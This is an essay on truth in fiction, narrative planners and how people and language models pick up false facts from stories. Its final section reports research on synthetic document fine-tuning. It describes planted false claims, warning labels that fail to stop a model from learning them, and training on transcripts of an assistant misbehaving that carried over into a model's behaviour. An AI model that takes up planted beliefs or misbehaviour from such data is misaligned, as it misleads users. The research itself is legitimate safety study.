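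Most readers will find that hard to accept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects it, arguing that Doyle's ignorance of an obscure biological fact should not alter what happens in his story. But accepting that the viper can climb creates a problem too. Futility Closet asks how a reader can follow Holmes's reasoning elsewhere if his world differs from ours in unstated ways.

Lewis's Analysis 2 replaces the facts with what the author's community took for granted. Lewis calls a belief *overt* in a community if nearly all its members hold it, nearly all of them think the others hold it too, and so on. The collective belief worlds are those in which all the overt beliefs are true. Analysis 2 applies the same test as before, but measures distance from these worlds, and a claim must pass from every one of them. No exact number of hairs on Napoleon's head is then true in the story,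 because the community had no common belief about the number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that Analysis 2 vindicates Holmes about the snake, since readers' reception of the story shows that they saw nothing to stop a swamp adder from climbing a rope. It adds that they probably had no such belief until they read the story and trusted Doyle. The argument therefore looks circular, because it uses a belief that readers took from the story to settle what is true in the story. If we count only what people believed beforehand, the adder can climb a rope in some collective belief worlds and not in others, so Analysis 2 doesn't settle whether Holmes is right.

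Analysis 2 also brings into stories beliefs that few modern readers would want there. Victorian England was openly religious, so under Analysis 2 it is true in a Victorian novel that God exists, if the novel never raises the question. It is likewise true in many older works that ghosts exist and that women are inferior to men.

| Claim | Simplest rule | Analysis 1 (actual facts) | Analysis 2 (shared beliefs) |
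|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes has a liver | Open | True | True |
| Baker Street is nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo | Open | True | True, at least if the community is London |
| The snake climbed the rope | Open | False | True or open, depending on when readers formed their belief |
| Napoleon had 100,001 hairs at Austerlitz (supposing he did) | Open | True | Open |
| God exists, in a Victorian novel that never raises the question | Open | True only if God actually exists | True |

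To apply Analysis 1, a system needs the text, one model of the actual world and some ranking of which facts to give up first. It doesn't need a separate copy of London for each story, because it can look up the stations in that model when somebody asks. To apply Analysis 2, it also needs to know when and where the story came from and what people there believed, including about each other's beliefs. It has to store Victorian errors about snakes as the beliefs of particular people, alongside its own beliefs about snakes.

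Neither analysis suits every purpose. Some critics hold that Hamlet has an Oedipus complex, which no one in Shakespeare's audience could have believed. If such complexes exist, the claim could be true only under Analysis 1. Analysis 2 is more useful to a reader who wants to know how Doyle expected the snake to get into the bedroom.

### Watson's wandering wound

Watson's old war wound is in his shoulder in one novel and in his leg in another. He had only one wound, so there is no possible world where somebody tells all the Holmes stories as known fact. Both analyses originally had a clause that made everything trivially true in stories that fit no possible world, so it would be true in the Holmes stories that Holmes was a cook in Paris.

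Lewis never accepted this result when the contradiction was plainly a slip by the author. In 1978 he proposed considering every way of making the stories consistent with as few changes as possible, and counting as true whatever holds in all the corrected versions. Under this method, which Lewis called the method of intersection, it is true that Watson has a wound, but not true that the wound is in his shoulder or that it is in his leg.

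By 1983 Lewis thought the earlier method discarded too much, including things that Doyle stated explicitly. He now preferred the method of union, which divides the stories into consistent fragments and counts a claim as true if it holds in at least one of them. Under this method, it is true that Watson had a wound in his shoulder and true that he had one in his leg, but not true that he had both, because no fragment contains both.

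The method of union therefore requires readers to give up a basic rule of reasoning, that two claims which are each true are also true together. If readers kept this rule, a single contradiction would let them derive any claim at all. Suppose the wound is in the leg in one fragment and not in the leg in another. From the first fragment, it follows that either the wound is in the leg or Holmes is a cook. Combined with the second, this implies that Holmes is a cook. A system that uses the method of union has to label each fact with its fragment and avoid drawing conclusions across fragments that conflict.

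If each story is its own fragment, a reader cannot combine compatible facts from different stories, such as Watson's profession and his landlady's name. The largest consistent fragments would allow this, but Lewis leaned towards the obvious divisions of a text, even if they leave out more than consistency requires. He thought that Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* changed its conception of time travel partway through, and that the book without its last chapters might be a natural fragment.

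Other stories contradict themselves on purpose. In Graham Priest's "Sylvan's Box", the characters find a box that is both empty and not empty, and Gregory Currie imagined a story whose hero disproves Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which has been proven. Cutting such a story into consistent pieces would remove its point. In 1978, Lewis held that we should not expect a useful notion of truth in blatantly impossible fiction. Many philosophers disagree, and some add impossible worlds to the possible ones. In a 2001 letter to Priest, Lewis agreed that impossible worlds would have many uses but said they seemed to require a distinction he did not understand, between subtle and blatant impossibilities. Lewis's critics seem to be right about how people read, because readers follow Priest's story without concluding that everything is true in it. But the critics have not agreed on a theory that explains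 how readers do this.

### Make-believe and the fictional author

Kendall Walton, another American philosopher, starts from children's games. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, then a stump hidden in a thicket is a bear in their game, even before anyone finds it. The stump is a prop, and together with the rules of the game it determines what the players should imagine. A novel is also a prop, and a claim is true in it if readers should imagine that it is true.

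Walton calls the truths evident in the work itself primary truths, and he considers two principles for deriving other truths from them. Under the Reality Principle, readers add whatever would have been true if the primary truths had held. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, they add whatever the author's society openly believed would have been true in that case. These principles are close to Lewis's two analyses, but Walton treats them as rules of thumb and doubts that any single principle governs readers' inferences.

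Stories about zombies support his doubt. If an author never says how her zombies move, readers will picture them stumbling forward. They get this from other zombie stories, not from biology or anyone's beliefs about the dead. Lewis's later reply accommodates such cases by borrowing from Walton and treating storytelling as a game in which authors pretend to pass on history and audiences pretend to learn it. Players of this game combine stories as students of history combine sources. If several tales say that dragons breathe fire, then a dragon called Scrulch breathes fire in a tale that doesn't mention it. Readers can also combine Doyle and Christie with the newspapers. Lewis thought it arguable that Holmes would then have solved the A.B.C. murders sooner than Poirot did, and would not have needed tapes to catch Nixon.

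Currie explains truth in a story without possible worlds. On his account, a claim is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the story's *fictional author* believes it. This fictional author is someone inside the storyworld who tells the story as known fact. He differs from the implied author, who is a reader's estimate of an actual person. An informed reader, who knows about the community that produced the work, would presumably infer that the teller of "The Speckled Band" agrees with Holmes about the snake and knows where Paddington is. Watson's wound is also less of a problem, since people sometimes hold conflicting beliefs. But the account fails for a story in which every claim is true, because nobody could believe every claim.

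When a narrator is unreliable, Currie has readers construct a second, completely reliable teller who speaks in the narrator's voice. For *Ackroyd*, this would be a hidden figure behind Sheppard who knows the truth and never appears. Derek Matravers objected that such a "shadowy meta-narrator" is gratuitous. The test of brevity also counts against the hidden figure, because Christie and Sheppard already explain everything it would explain. Lewis needs no such figure. In his 1978 article, he advised readers to consider the worlds where the telling really is whatever it purports to be. For *Ackroyd*, those are worlds where a murderer writes a careful account and confesses at the end.

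Lewis himself raised a problem, using a comic song. The singer plays Ugly Dave, an old one-eyed stockman whose boasts grow until he is "duke of every blasted thing". Dave is lying in the song, but in the tale he tells, he really is duke of everything. So the singer pretends to be a man who pretends to tell the truth. Lewis asked how this differs from simply pretending to be a man who tells the truth, and said he had no answer.

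A listener can at least tell which of the two is going on. A liar who wants admiration would make bigger and bigger claims, and a singer who wants laughs would give him claims too big to believe. The idea that Dave is honest and really is duke of everything explains the same words poorly. This reasoning shows why listeners infer that Dave is lying, but it doesn't define pretending to pretend.

### Claims that readers refuse

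Readers will accept dragons, time travel and a climbing viper on an author's word, but they are much less willing to accept moral claims. In Walton's example, a narrator says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Most readers will accept that Giselda killed the baby, but not that she was right, even in the story. David Hume noticed this reluctance in the eighteenth century, and philosophers now call it *imaginative resistance*. It also applies to claims about humor. If an author tells us that a feeble joke was the funniest ever told, we conclude that the characters are easily amused.

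Tamar Gendler has argued that readers are mainly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine such things, because they suspect the author of recommending the moral view for the actual world. Brian Weatherson points instead to the way some facts depend on others. Whether a killing is right depends on what happened and why, so an author who has settled those matters cannot separately decide whether it was right. Weatherson's explanation covers the joke better, since few readers would fear that an author was trying to corrupt their sense of humour. Gendler's explains why the Giselda sentence provokes distaste and the joke does not.

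Deleting contradictions gives a reasonable result here if, as many philosophers think, basic moral truths are the same in every possible world. The sentence about Giselda is then impossible by itself, so no consistent fragment can include it, while the rest of the story is kept. Analysis 2 does worse, because if the author's community openly held that girls' lives were worth less, its beliefs would support the narrator.

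Readers may also have to decide whether the author wants them to reject a narrator's judgment. Huckleberry Finn believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but readers conclude that he is doing right, as Mark Twain intended. Readers cannot learn Twain's intention from Huck's words alone, so they have to form some view of the author's purposes, as they do with Sheppard's excuses.

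### What comes back from a story

Readers can also learn facts about the actual world from a story. Stokke (2025) argues in *Fiction as a defeater* that this is never ordinary learning from what someone tells us. The fact that a work is fiction undermines beliefs based on its statements, and a reader gains knowledge only if something else removes that doubt. Knowing that the novelist checks her history carefully might be enough. A reader who believes the statements without such a reason risks *leakage*, treating something true only in the story as true of the actual world.

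Lewis described two ways a story can teach readers without their having to trust it. First, it can show that something is possible. He found it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar, and thought that a sufficiently worked-out story about one would prove that there could. Second, a story can state something that readers already have plenty of evidence for but had never thought to ask about. The first way can fail because, under the method of union, several things can be true in a story although they could not all be true together, so the story may persuade readers that something is possible when it is not. The second can fail when readers' stored evidence is misleading, since they may then believe a falsehood as soon as somebody states it.

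To explain how people avoid leakage, some psychologists suppose that a person who is pretending keeps two models, one of reality and one of the imagined situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that having two models is not enough for pretending. A sleepwalker uses one model to steer round the furniture and the other to dream, but she isn't pretending. On one influential view, she would also have to represent the imagined model as imagined, a distinction that Lewis's prefix "in the story" marks in language. Critics reply that small children pretend long before they have any concept of a story or a representation.

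### Suppose a burglar

Lewis remarked in passing that an example in philosophy is "just a concise bit of fiction". His theory of fiction was close to his theory of hypotheticals from the start. The University of Manchester's *letter of the month october 2018* (2018) presents a letter in which Lewis tells Walton that "Truth in Fiction" was once a section of his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. In that book, "if this were so, that would be so" is true, roughly, when "that" holds in the closest worlds where "this" does. Analysis 1 applies the same test, with a whole story in place of the "if" clause.

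Suppose a householder asks which window a burglar would choose to get into her house unseen. She has made up an agent and given him one goal. She takes everything else from the real world, including the street lamp, the hedge and what people can generally climb. Suppose also that the burglar multiplies his chance of opening each window by his chance of not being seen there. With invented figures, the front window gives him 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the side window 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the back window 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so he chooses the back window.

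Now suppose the latch on the side window is broken, so the window is certain to open. The side window's value rises to 1 × 0.7 = 0.70, making it the best choice, but the burglar will choose it only if he knows about the latch. A fact can therefore be true in the hypothetical without the burglar knowing it, so a system that answers the question needs a model of the house and a separate model of what a burglar would know about it.

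The householder may not know about the latch either. Analysis 1 includes it anyway, which helps her, because she wants to find the weak point in her actual house, not in the house as she believes it to be. A hypothetical differs from "The Speckled Band" in this respect. Someone worried about a viper in her ventilator wants to know whether a viper can really climb down a bell-rope. What Doyle's readers believed about vipers doesn't help her, though it may determine what happened in the story.

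The answer to a hypothetical also applies to the actual world more easily than a statement in a novel does. If the householder has her facts right, a burglar who wanted to get in unseen really would try the back window, so she can fit a lock there. That conditional is true even if no such burglar exists. Her goal of a safer house explains why she imagined a burglar who wants to go unseen, but it must not influence which window he picks.

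A novelist has more freedom than the householder. She can send her burglar through the front window because the plot requires a constable to see him, and readers will accept the choice and look for a reason within the story, such as drink or bravado. If the householder decided that her burglar had used the front window because that made a better story, she would be wrong.

A character's goal can change during a role-play. Two children are playing burglars, and one has crept round to the back window when the other announces that the burglar has come to return a clock he once stole, and hopes the family will catch him doing it. If the children mean that he has just changed his mind, there is no contradiction. If they mean that he wanted this all along, the creeping needs a new explanation, perhaps that he lost his nerve. If they don't care which, the game is like Asimov's novel, with one fragment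 before the announcement and another after it. By the method of union, it is true in the game that he wanted to go unseen and true that he wanted to be caught, but not that he wanted both. An observer has to use the first goal to explain why he chose the back window, and the second to predict whether he will now ring the doorbell.

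## Story planners that serve an author's goal and the characters' goals

If a plot needs a burglar to go to a particular window, a program that writes the story has to get him there and give him a reason to choose it. Its programmers have to specify how it does both. In programs called *narrative planners*, the author's goal and the characters' goals are separate entries that anyone can inspect.

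An ordinary planner starts with the facts that are true at the beginning, the facts that must be true at the end, and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects. One common type of planner works backwards from the ending. It takes a required fact, adds an action that makes it true, and treats that action's preconditions as new requirements. It repeats this until the starting facts meet all the remaining requirements. It also orders the actions so that none undoes something a later one needs.

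Riedl and Young (2010), in *Narrative Planning: Balancing Plot and Character*, imagine giving such a planner a king, a knight, a princess and a castle with a tower. The story must end with the king dead and the princess in the locked tower. In one valid two-step plan, the princess kills the king and then locks herself in the tower. This plan fits Lugowski's "motivation from behind", since both events happen only because the ending requires them.

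The programmer could forbid princesses to kill kings, but that would also rule out a story in which a princess kills a king in self-defence. An older kind of program avoided the problem by simulating the characters. James Meehan's Tale-Spin, from 1976, worked out from moment to moment what each character would do, and some of its fables were very short and oddly structured. Unlike an ordinary planner, Tale-Spin gave its characters goals and did not have to reach a required ending.

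### Frames of commitment

Riedl and Young's planner, IPOCL, represents both the author's goal and the characters' goals. The author's goal is the required ending, and no character needs to want any part of it. If the ending requires the king to die, for example, the king presumably does not want that. Characters can acquire goals partway through the story, and the planner has to find goals that would explain their actions.

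It records each one in a *frame of commitment*. A frame names a character, a goal, and the actions the character takes to reach it, the last of which achieves the goal. Some earlier event must have given the character that goal. Riedl and Young call accidents, involuntary reactions and forces of nature *happenings*, and these need no frame. Every other action in a finished story must belong to at least one frame.

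The planner builds the frames as it works backwards from the ending:

1. When it adds a character's action, it can pick one of the action's effects as the thing the character wanted, and open a frame for that goal.
2. It looks for an earlier event that could have given the character the goal. If it finds none, it adds one.
3. It checks whether the character's earlier actions helped to bring about anything in the frame, and decides whether to include them.
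4. An action that belongs to no frame is an *orphan*. The planner cannot repair an orphan directly. If no frame has adopted it by the end, the planner abandons that plan and tries another.

In one of Riedl and Young's examples, the author requires only that the President become corrupt. The planner adds a bribe from a villain, which makes the President corrupt, transfers the villain's money to him, and gives the villain control over him. From these effects, the planner selects control of the President as the villain's goal, so the bribe serves both the author's goal and the villain's.

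The villain needs money for a bribe, so the planner has the hero hand it over, and gives the hero a reason by having the villain coerce him. At first the coercion is an orphan, an action that doesn't yet serve any goal of the villain's. But because it leads the hero to provide the bribe money, the planner can add it to the villain's frame, the set of actions the villain takes to reach a goal.

### Aladdin without the dragon

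Riedl and Young's main example requires King Jafar to be married to Jasmine and the genie to be dead. In a cut-down version, Jafar already has the magic lamp and controls the genie.

The planner starts with the wedding of Jafar and Jasmine. Both must want it, so the planner opens a frame for each of them, at first without a motive. To give Jafar a motive, it adds a happening in which he sees Jasmine and falls in love. To give Jasmine one, it adds a spell that makes her love Jafar and want to marry him. The genie needs a reason to cast the spell, so the planner adds a command from Jafar. This command can become part of Jafar's frame, because the wedding depends on the spell the genie casts in response.

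For the other half of the ending, the planner has Aladdin kill the genie. Aladdin needs a motive, so the planner adds a second happening, in which the genie's appearance frightens him. Finally, it puts the killing after the spell, because the genie must be alive to cast it.

| | Event | Goal it serves | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jafar falls in love with Jasmine | None (a happening) | |
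| 2 | Jafar commands the genie to make Jasmine love him | Jafar's, to marry Jasmine | Event 1 |
| 3 | The genie casts the spell | The genie's, to make Jasmine love Jafar | Event 2 |
| 4 | The genie frightens Aladdin | None (a happening) | |
| 5 | Aladdin kills the genie | Aladdin's, to have the genie dead | Event 4 |
| 6 | Jafar and Jasmine marry | Each one's, to marry the other | Events 1 and 3 |

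In the full version, a dragon on a mountain has the lamp, and Jafar orders Aladdin, his loyal knight, to fetch it. IPOCL took about 12 hours to find this story, including more than 11 hours spent freeing memory. It ran out of memory unless it was given a list of plausible goals for each character, which excluded goals such as Jafar wanting Jasmine dead.

In *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning*, Haslum (2014) solved the same problem in about 45 seconds with an ordinary planner. He made a separate copy of each action for each goal that might motivate it. Unless an action achieves the goal itself, the character must later use its result for the same goal. An ordinary planner can therefore keep the characters' goals separate from the author's, with this extra bookkeeping.

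### A test with readers

Riedl and Young tested whether frames of commitment help readers understand why characters act. They gave the same Aladdin problem to IPOCL and to an ordinary planner, and used a simple program to turn both plans into English. In the ordinary planner's story, Aladdin kills the dragon and brings Jafar the lamp although nobody has asked him to, and Jafar falls in love with Jasmine only just before the wedding.

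Thirty-two computer science undergraduates each read one of the stories and rated possible answers to questions such as why Aladdin killed the dragon, from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). The IPOCL story had 82 question-answer pairs and the shorter one had 52. QUEST, an existing psychological model of how people answer questions about stories, predicted which answers readers would find good.

If a story makes its characters' motives clear, its readers should rate the predicted good answers higher and the poor ones lower. Good answers averaged 3.20 for IPOCL and 2.99 for the ordinary planner, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.0585). Poor answers averaged 1.19 for IPOCL and 1.30 for the ordinary planner, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

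The comparison has a serious flaw, although Riedl and Young call the result strong evidence. The IPOCL text states many motives outright, including "Aladdin wants the genie to die." Riedl and Young believe, perhaps rightly, that readers would have inferred these motives anyway, but the test cannot separate the effect of a better plot from the effect of being told the motives. It also used only one story from each planner, and IPOCL's was longer.

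### Sabre: characters who can be wrong

In IPOCL's stories, every character who commits to a goal achieves it, so a hero can defeat a villain only after the villain has achieved his goal. Ware and Siler (2021) describe Sabre, a planner without this restriction. Sabre replaces fixed goals with *utility functions*, which score each state of the storyworld. The author and each character have their own utility function.

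In the running example, Tom has one coin and needs medicine for his grandmother. A merchant at the market sells it for a coin, a guard there wants to punish criminals, and a bandit camps nearby. The author's score is 2 if Tom gets the medicine home, 1 if he dies, and 0 otherwise. The merchant's score is the number of coins she has, or 0 if she becomes a criminal.

Sabre also records what each character believes, what each believes the others believe, and so on without limit. An action makes sense for a character if the character can imagine a plan that starts with it and leads to a higher score. Let s be the actual state of the storyworld, let β(c, s) be the state that character c believes it to be in, and let α(plan, state) be the result of carrying out a plan from a given state. The main condition is

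u(c, α(plan, β(c, s))) > u(c, β(c, s)),

where u(c, …) is c's score. The actual state matters only through what c believes about it. The imagined plan must also be free of unnecessary steps, and whatever it requires of other characters must make sense for them.

Tom's walk to the market passes this test. The merchant doesn't know that he has a coin, so she has no reason to go to his cottage and sell him medicine. But Tom can predict that she will see the coin when he arrives, and will then agree to sell. To explain why he sets out, Sabre needs Tom's beliefs about what the merchant will believe.

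The whole story has to raise the author's score, starting from the actual initial state. Every action must make sense to the characters who willingly take part. For example, a bandit needs a reason to attack Tom, but Tom doesn't need one because he isn't a willing participant.

A character's plan need not succeed. If the bandit robs Tom on his way home, Tom's walk still makes sense because he expected to arrive with the medicine. IPOCL would have to treat the walk as an orphan unless it served another goal that Tom achieved. Sabre would still have to continue the story until Tom died or got the medicine home, because a robbery alone leaves the author's score at 0.

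Ware and Siler removed goals and beliefs one at a time to check whether both were necessary. For two versions of Tom's story, they searched all plans up to the shortest length at which Sabre could succeed. On average, the full program accepted one plan. When characters knew everything, it accepted none, presumably because the plots depended on somebody being mistaken. When characters had beliefs but needed no motives, it accepted 14, of which the full program rejected 13.

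The program takes about six hours on average to find a first solution for Tom's story. Its characters can hold false beliefs but can't be unsure. Ware and Siler acknowledge that this makes murder mysteries difficult, since a detective like Poirot has to keep several suspects in mind.

### Reading a plan backwards

The records these planners keep suggest a way to find the author's influence in a finished story. A reader can take an action, ask which goal it served and what gave the character that goal, and continue until there are no more motives to find. For example, Aladdin killed the genie because he wanted it dead, and he wanted it dead because it had frightened him. But the genie was not trying to frighten anyone, so the motives stop there.

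IPOCL's log shows that the planner added the killing to the plan first, then added the fright to give Aladdin a motive. Likewise, it added the wedding first, then Jafar's falling in love as the motive. The ending depended on the fright and the falling in love, though no character arranged either. The timing also helped, because if the genie had frightened Aladdin earlier, he might have killed it before it could cast the spell.

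Coincidences like these are evidence of an author. Suppose that, if nobody were arranging events, Jafar would have a 1 in 10 chance of falling in love with Jasmine at first sight, and the genie would have a 1 in 10 chance of frightening Aladdin at a moment that suited the wedding. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100. An author who needed this ending might choose these two accidents, out of all those that would do, with a probability of 1 in 5. The pair is then 20 times as likely if somebody arranged it, and a reader who began undecided should now be about 95% sure that somebody did. (The figures are invented.)

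But people also choose which true stories to tell. If a courtier wrote about the wedding only because its events fit together so neatly, his account would contain the coincidences whether or not he had made them up. They would show only that somebody had selected the events.

The same kind of reasoning applies when a character's failure is convenient for the author. The king in the first example might fight the knight and try hard to live, but the author has already decided that he will die. One lost fight is weak evidence of that decision, because somebody has to lose. If the king is much the better swordsman and trips at the decisive moment, his goals and abilities no longer explain the result, and a reader has more reason to explain it by the author's goal.

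The author's influence is harder to see in a story by Sabre, because even failed actions make sense for the characters who take them. The bandit might have good reason to wait at the crossroads in either the morning or the afternoon, and Sabre can choose whichever time leads to an ending the author prefers. Her decision seems reasonable on its own, so a reader can see the author's influence only in how many reasonable decisions happen to lead to the same ending.

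The method cannot always recover the characters' goals either. The villain who bribes the President might want to control him or simply want him corrupt, and the bribe fits both goals. Readers in Riedl and Young's experiment were also likely to accept a motive as a good answer if nothing in the story ruled it out, even though the ordinary planner had not given the characters any motives.

### What language models keep and drop

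Wang and Kreminski (2025) tested language models on the full Aladdin problem in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*. The models had to choose from a fixed list of actions, and a logic program checked their plans. OpenAI's o1 produced a valid plan in about 14 of 30 attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15, while GPT-4o never succeeded. On a story about a secret agent, in which the main character and the author had the same goal, o1 and Claude 3.7 succeeded every time.

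Most of o1's failed Aladdin plans were physically possible but included actions without a proper motive. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it seems threatening, then takes the lamp for no reason the plan has established. The failed plans often relied on motives from outside the story, which the prompt told the models not to do. Much stronger models have since replaced all the models tested. Glaive, a specialised narrative planner, solves the original problem in only 0.06 seconds.

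Systems that use language models to write stories differ in how much they separate the author's goal from the characters' goals. The proof-of-concept system in *StoryVerse* (Wang, Zhou and Ledo, 2024) keeps most of this separation. The story's author writes outlines such as "a character gets into a life-threatening accident", and a language model turns them into specific actions. A model playing the character then checks whether the character has a motive for each action, and if not, the planner tries again.

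In one example, an ant slips into the water while looking for food, and a dove rescues it. The author asked for an accident without saying which character should have it. The ant was near the water because it wanted food, but it fell in because the author wanted a character to be in danger.

Other systems give the author's goal to the characters as well. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), the model that plays each character receives the character's own goals and the current goal of the story. A second model rejects actions that are out of character or do not advance the story. An innkeeper in this system could know that the plot required the traveller to stay for the burglary, although the second model might stop him from acting on that knowledge too obviously.

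*CreAgentive* (2025) goes further by having the characters work together on a shared goal for each chapter. Riedl and Young had warned about this kind of design because, if a program does not distinguish the author's goals from the characters', even a hero and his enemy can seem to conspire to bring about the ending.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that do the reverse, BookWorld and StoryBox. In both, characters first act on their own goals or motivations, and a separate model then writes up what happened. This is closer to Tale-Spin, since the writer mainly influences how the story is told.

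Some systems treat motives as optional or omit them. In *Authoring for Living Worlds* (2026), a "director" model plans the scenes, and another model may then add notes marking that one event motivates another. IPOCL, by contrast, would reject a story without these links.

*LLM-Based Authoring of Agent-Based Narratives through Scene Descriptions* (Regmi and Mousas, 2025) uses a single request to a language model to script every character in an animated scene. The script specifies which objects each character goes to, how fast and for how long, but not why. In one example, a character switches on a light, sits down at a computer and later moves to a chair. A viewer will probably think he wanted to get some work done, although the script contains no such goal.

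## False facts learned from stories, by people and by language models

Readers fill in what a story leaves out, such as a man's motive for switching on a light. They also learn facts from stories, and some of those facts are false. This happens even though novels and films are usually labelled as fiction. Readers who know that *Ackroyd* is a novel don't believe that a real Dr Sheppard stabbed his friend, but they are much less likely to question a date or a capital city that a character mentions in passing.

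### Errors planted in short stories

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, some correct and some wrong, and took a general knowledge test after a short delay. People who had read a fact in a story were more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and rereading the stories strengthened the effect. After a week, the effect was strongest for the questions people had already answered once.

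The readers knew that they were using the stories to answer, but the stories also made them more likely to believe that they had known the answers before the experiment. This happened even with wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the stories. In *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) write that readers pick up errors, such as a reference to St Petersburg as the capital of Russia, even when the errors contradict well-known facts.

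Learning facts this way is usually sensible. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 background facts in the novels someone reads are correct. If she believes them all, she learns 5 errors but also 95 truths that she would miss if she believed none. The psychologists had planted enough errors to make this habit unsafe, which raises the question of whether a warning would have helped.

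Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning readers and helping them watch for errors mostly did not stop them from repeating false facts from stories. In their first experiment, warning students that the stories contained errors made no difference. In the second, they warned everyone and used stories written at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade level. Readers of the easier stories repeated just as many errors, even though they should have had more attention left for spotting them. In the third, readers pressed a key each time they noticed an error, which reduced the effect without eliminating it. *Research Bulletin* (Dreyer, 2013), a summary of these experiments, reports that about 5% of the errors readers had caught still appeared in their answers.

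Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* reports two experiments in which people watched clips from history films and studied accurate texts on the same topics. When a clip contradicted the text, they often recalled the film's version a week later, but a specific warning before the clip substantially reduced these mistakes. Unlike a general warning, a specific one identifies the few false facts among the many true ones. The people in this study had also read the correct version, which may have helped.

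Keeping fiction strictly apart from reality can also stop people from using what they learn from it. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which children heard stories containing the solutions to two problems, then faced similar problems in the real world. Children who heard realistic stories successfully applied 1.36 solutions on average, compared with 0.64 for those who heard fantasy stories. Both groups remembered the solutions equally well.

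### Tags for source and scope

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed in 2000 that human minds store some information with tags, which can record who said it and the scope within which it holds, such as one story, one person's beliefs or a supposition. People can freely combine untagged information with everything else they know, but they draw conclusions from tagged information only within its scope. A reader can therefore work out what Holmes will do next without expecting to meet him.

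A single "not real" tag would be too crude to keep facts from different stories apart. In *What does Batman think about SpongeBob?*, Skolnick and Bloom (2006) asked whether young children sort fictional characters into separate worlds, as adults do. Scientific American's *SpongeBob vs. Batman* reports that they questioned 24 adults and 24 children aged four to six. The children most often answered that Batman is not real, that Batman thinks Robin is real, and that Batman does not think the cartoon fish Nemo is real. Children of this age therefore already have something like a separate scope for each story.

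The children made one mistake that adults rarely made: they said that Batman thinks Robin is make-believe. This is leakage in the opposite direction, because the child knows that Batman's world is invented and attributes that knowledge to Batman. Comics Beat's *Children think Batman thinks Robin doesn't exist* gives the more modest explanation that children have trouble taking Batman's perspective and report what they know instead. The mistake disappeared in a second study, which used a less explicit task about how characters act towards one another.

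Even adults do not always treat scopes as symmetrical. Futility Closet's *Fancy That* (2024) quotes Skolnick and Bloom's view that James Bond, whose world is much like ours, should think Cinderella is make-believe, while Cinderella should have no opinion about Bond.

The experiments with planted errors are harder to explain by tags alone. Readers remembered using the stories, so they had kept at least part of the source tag, but they still used the information outside the stories. Perhaps they never limited its scope to the story, since a sentence about the capital of Russia seems to be about Russia even in a story. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that source monitoring, the process of working out where a memory came from, cannot by itself explain how people keep fact and fiction apart.

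*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports a similar effect outside fiction. Information that people first took to be correct often continues to affect their reasoning after a correction, even when they remember the correction well.

### Training a language model on labelled falsehoods

A false story can be in a language model's prompt, where the model processes it together with the question, or in its training data, where it changes the model's internal settings. Labels have very different effects in the two cases.

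Researchers study the second case with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on generated documents that treat some claim as true. These might include an encyclopedia entry, a magazine article and a forum thread. AI developers use the technique to shape a model's values, and safety researchers use it to see how a model behaves when it has a particular false belief.

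In *Negation Neglect*, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings prevent a model from learning the claims in such documents. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They generated thousands of varied documents for each claim. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), which proposes a remedy, mentions Reddit threads arguing over whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

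Mayne and colleagues then added several sentences of warning before and after each document. One warning that Penman quotes includes the sentence "The scenario presented is wholly imaginary from beginning to end." They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim. The questions were of four types, and some were meant to catch a model that merely repeated the claim.

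| Documents about the claim | Answers that treat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2.5% |
| In training, without warnings | 92.4% |
| In training, with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| In the prompt, with the same warnings | 15.3% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase in belief. Adding more warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Mayne and colleagues found the same effect in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

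"Belief" here means answering as if the claim were true. The questions do not directly measure what a model represents internally. Researchers use truth probes for that, including on models that are playing a role.

Mayne and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on claims with one of four qualifications added to the text. One described the claim as fictional, which is the most relevant condition for stories, and another gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. The model treated the claims as true in 12.0% of answers before training and in more than 97% afterwards, for every qualification. Labelling a claim as fiction therefore did not noticeably prevent leakage.

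These results don't show that people are much better than models at using labels. The 5% of recognised errors that readers repeated can't be compared with the 88.6%, because the tests were so different. A person who reads a warning and then a story is also more like a model with both in its prompt. In that setting the model rejected the claim in most of its answers, whereas the label failed when it had to change what the model stored.

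The effect can extend from facts to behaviour. Mayne and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which an assistant misbehaved, with a note at the start that the model should not respond this way. One Qwen model misbehaved about as often as a copy trained on the same conversations without the note, although some other models did not.

### Negation inside the sentence

Labels failed, but two other corrections worked better. In one version, Mayne and colleagues added the true account to the warnings, for example that the American sprinter Noah Lyles won the race. The rate of belief was then 39.9%, and was highest for the more plausible claims. In another version, they generated new documents that treated the claim as a myth and negated it within a single sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." For the two claims tested this way, belief was 0% and 7%.

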